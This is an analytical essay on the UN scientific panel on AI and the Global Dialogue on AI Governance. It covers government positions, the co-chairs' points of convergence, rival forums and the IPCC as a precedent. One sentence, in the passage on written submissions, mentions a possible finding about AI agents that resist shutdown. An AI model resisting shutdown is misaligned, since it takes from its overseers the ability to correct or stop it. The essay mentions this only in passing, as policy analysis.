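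In *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' transcript of the opening, Bengio tells governments that making policy "will be your role to play". He then adds his own view that the present path is "seriously dangerous" and that governments need to wake up. He labels this as opinion, which keeps him within the mandate, but his remarks are unlikely to have reassured officials who shared Kratsios's view that the Dialogue spreads fear.

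The United States took part in the meeting at a low level, though Aneja and Gupta describe it as absent or peripheral. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in Kratsios's office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty, according to Tanner and colleagues. The European Commission's Roberto Viola called for a credible, independent scientific baseline, which is close to what the Panel is supposed to provide.

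The more than 1,500 written submissions to consultations before the meeting suggest which findings governments might use. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups, such as companies and civil society, put safety first. Governments may therefore be more likely to use a finding about how to train officials or collect language data than one about AI agents that resist shutdown, even if the second is more alarming.

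The Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary in September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence":

- AI holds great promise for development, provided that people weigh its opportunities against its risks and that countries build capacity as well as gaining access.
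- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Governments and others must consider human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and in particular protect children.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to work on it together.

None of the four points of agreement is the Panel's central warning that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities, although safe and trustworthy AI was one of the Dialogue's four themes. This does not mean that governments rejected the warning. Points that demand little of anyone are easier to agree on, and the most serious risks raise the hardest questions about who should slow down or open up their systems.

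The fourth area is also hard to reconcile with the US belief that AI governance must be local. The co-chairs did acknowledge, in a passage quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Those differences cover most of what governments would need to settle before negotiating rules.

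Aneja and Gupta of the Digital Futures Lab object that the Dialogue has no authority to turn talk into commitments. They argue that researchers and affected communities documented many of AI's harms long ago, so the main task now is to act. They want the Dialogue to separate questions that need more discussion from well-established harms, and to use those harms as grounds for demanding mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines.

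The sorting is a good idea, and the Panel could help by rating how strong the evidence is for each harm. Enforceable red lines, however, would need the agreement of the same governments that could not settle on scope or priorities. Aneja and Gupta's more modest proposals are to give regulators and civil society procurement standards, disclosure requirements and frameworks for reporting incidents. These look easier to carry out. For example, a government can put conditions in its own contracts with AI suppliers without the agreement of other UN members.

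### The road to September 2027

The Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, had been pushing for a more practical process since before the first Dialogue. In January, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) called for an inclusive and "action-orientated" process. In November, the Center argued that the Panel and the second Dialogue are most valuable together, and that the new co-chairs could use the Panel's work as a "scientific compass" for their consultations and for the structure of the meeting.

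This would give the Panel influence earlier. In Geneva, the Dialogue's co-chairs organised the themes before the Panel had published anything. This time they have the preliminary report and two thematic briefs to start from. They will not have the first full annual report until shortly before the May meeting, however, so any earlier consultations will have to rely on the thinner evidence in the preliminary report and briefs.

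The new co-chairs, appointed on 16 October, are the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. Both countries spoke at the June briefing, and their statements suggest what they may want from the Panel. South Korea asked it to establish exactly where global governance is justified and which existing arrangements work. It also wanted governance to be "evidence-driven rather than fear-driven". American officials might find that wording easier to accept than most of what they heard in Geneva. Saint Kitts and Nevis, speaking for the Caribbean Community, described work on a regional policy framework and on AI that could warn small islands of disasters.

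The co-chairs have to find understandings that governments will agree on in time for the September review, which is harder than their predecessors' job of only recording what people said. If they insist on unanimity, the United States or any other determined government could reduce a finding to something very general. Accepting a majority could keep more of the substance, but they might lose the support of the countries where most advanced AI is built.

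The UN will also change leaders when Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026. Participants in a July discussion organised by Tanner and colleagues thought this made the path forward less clear, and noted that the Dialogue is due to meet only once more under its present mandate. Amandeep Gill, whose office coordinates the next meeting, told the Geneva audience that the process "cannot be just one or two iterations", but governments will decide whether it continues.

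### Where else governments can turn

The UN is now one of several competing tracks, as Fair Observer expected. The table compares the main alternatives, using figures from Tanner and colleagues and the OECD's written submission to the Dialogue.

| Channel | Who takes part | What it offers governments |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | Independent experts, chaired by Bengio | A synthesis of evidence on the safety of advanced AI |
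| Global Partnership on AI, at the OECD | 46 countries and the European Union | Shared definitions, policy tools and over 500 experts |
| G7 | Seven large advanced economies and the European Union | Joint declarations and direct talks with AI executives |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories, led by the United States | Secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 countries that signed the founding agreement, led by China | Help with building AI capacity |

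Some of these do not compete with the Panel. Pax Silica is about supply chains, and a country can join it and still want independent science. El Salvador joined in late June, less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the Geneva Dialogue. Costa Rica, which had helped negotiate the resolution that created the Panel, joined at the same time. China's organisation has drawn few African members and no Western ones so far, and some people at the July discussion dismissed it as mostly for show.

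The OECD is a closer rival. It keeps a database of more than 2,200 AI policies from over 88 jurisdictions and organisations, and many national rules already reflect its definition of an AI system. The United States is also a member. In its submission, the OECD sensibly urged the Dialogue to build on this work and avoid duplication, though doing so would also preserve the OECD's own place. Most developing countries, which pressed hardest for a UN body, are not members. The obvious arrangement would be for the Panel to use the OECD's data and add evidence from the countries the data cover poorly.

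Direct talks between the United States and China could matter more than any of these for the most advanced systems. At the July discussion, participants doubted that the Assembly would achieve much unless the two countries cooperated on specific problems, such as how to respond when something goes wrong with a model that anyone can download. In September, Axios reported that the United States had announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The two presidents discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. According to a December article by Catherine Thorbecke, Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

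The United States and China can move faster as a pair than 193 governments can, and they control most of the relevant computing power. But everyone else would learn only what the two chose to reveal. An independent assessment would then be more useful to other countries, since neither Washington nor Beijing has much reason to publish an unflattering account of its own companies.

### What influence would look like

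Mentions in speeches are the easiest evidence of influence to find and the least informative. Guterres built his Geneva address around the Panel's findings, but he had called for AI rules for years and would no doubt have done so again without them. Some participants at the July discussion thought the Panel's report had a more specific effect, which was to give the UN an account of AI that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building.

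Even when policy changes, it can be hard to tell whether the Panel influenced it. The Panel reported on harm to children, and two months later the Dialogue's co-chairs listed child protection as an area of convergence. But G7 leaders had called for a safer digital space for minors in mid-June, two weeks before the Panel published, so governments were already taking up the issue. The Panel may have strengthened their case or made no difference.

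The *International AI Safety Report* provides better examples. According to Tanner and colleagues, the reporting provisions of California's SB 53 draw partly on it. The law, which requires developers of frontier models to disclose how they manage severe risks, was signed in September 2025, about eight months after the first full report came out. Participants in the July discussion also said that the report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law. This evidence is weaker because they spoke anonymously, but if they are right, two rival powers have used the same scientific source without negotiating with each other.

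In both cases, legislators found categories or findings they could use and put them into their own rules, and the evidence did not have to pass through a UN meeting. The Panel's report came out five months ago, too recently for most legislatures to have based a law on it. When they do, it may be hard to tell which report influenced them, since the Panel relied on the safety report for part of its assessment.

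The IPCC shows that a scientific body can influence governments, but that this can take decades. Governments set it up in 1988, it published its first assessment in 1990, and they adopted the UN climate convention in 1992 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. Global emissions continued to rise even after that, so agreeing on the science did not guarantee action. Governments have also disagreed over whether to officially recognize the IPCC's findings. At the 2018 climate talks in Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" its report on 1.5°C of warming.

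The IPCC's most practical, though less well known, influence is on how countries count their greenhouse gas emissions. The Paris Agreement requires them to use methods that the IPCC has accepted, which makes national figures comparable and leaves each government free to choose its own policies.

AI has no equivalent yet, but incident reporting might be a good place for one. California and New York have coordinated on how to define an AI incident, because different definitions would make their reports hard to compare. The OECD has a common reporting framework, and the Panel discussed incident reporting in its September brief. It could assess which definitions and methods best capture serious failures without telling any government to adopt them. Regulators who wanted comparable reports would then have a scientific reason to choose the same ones.
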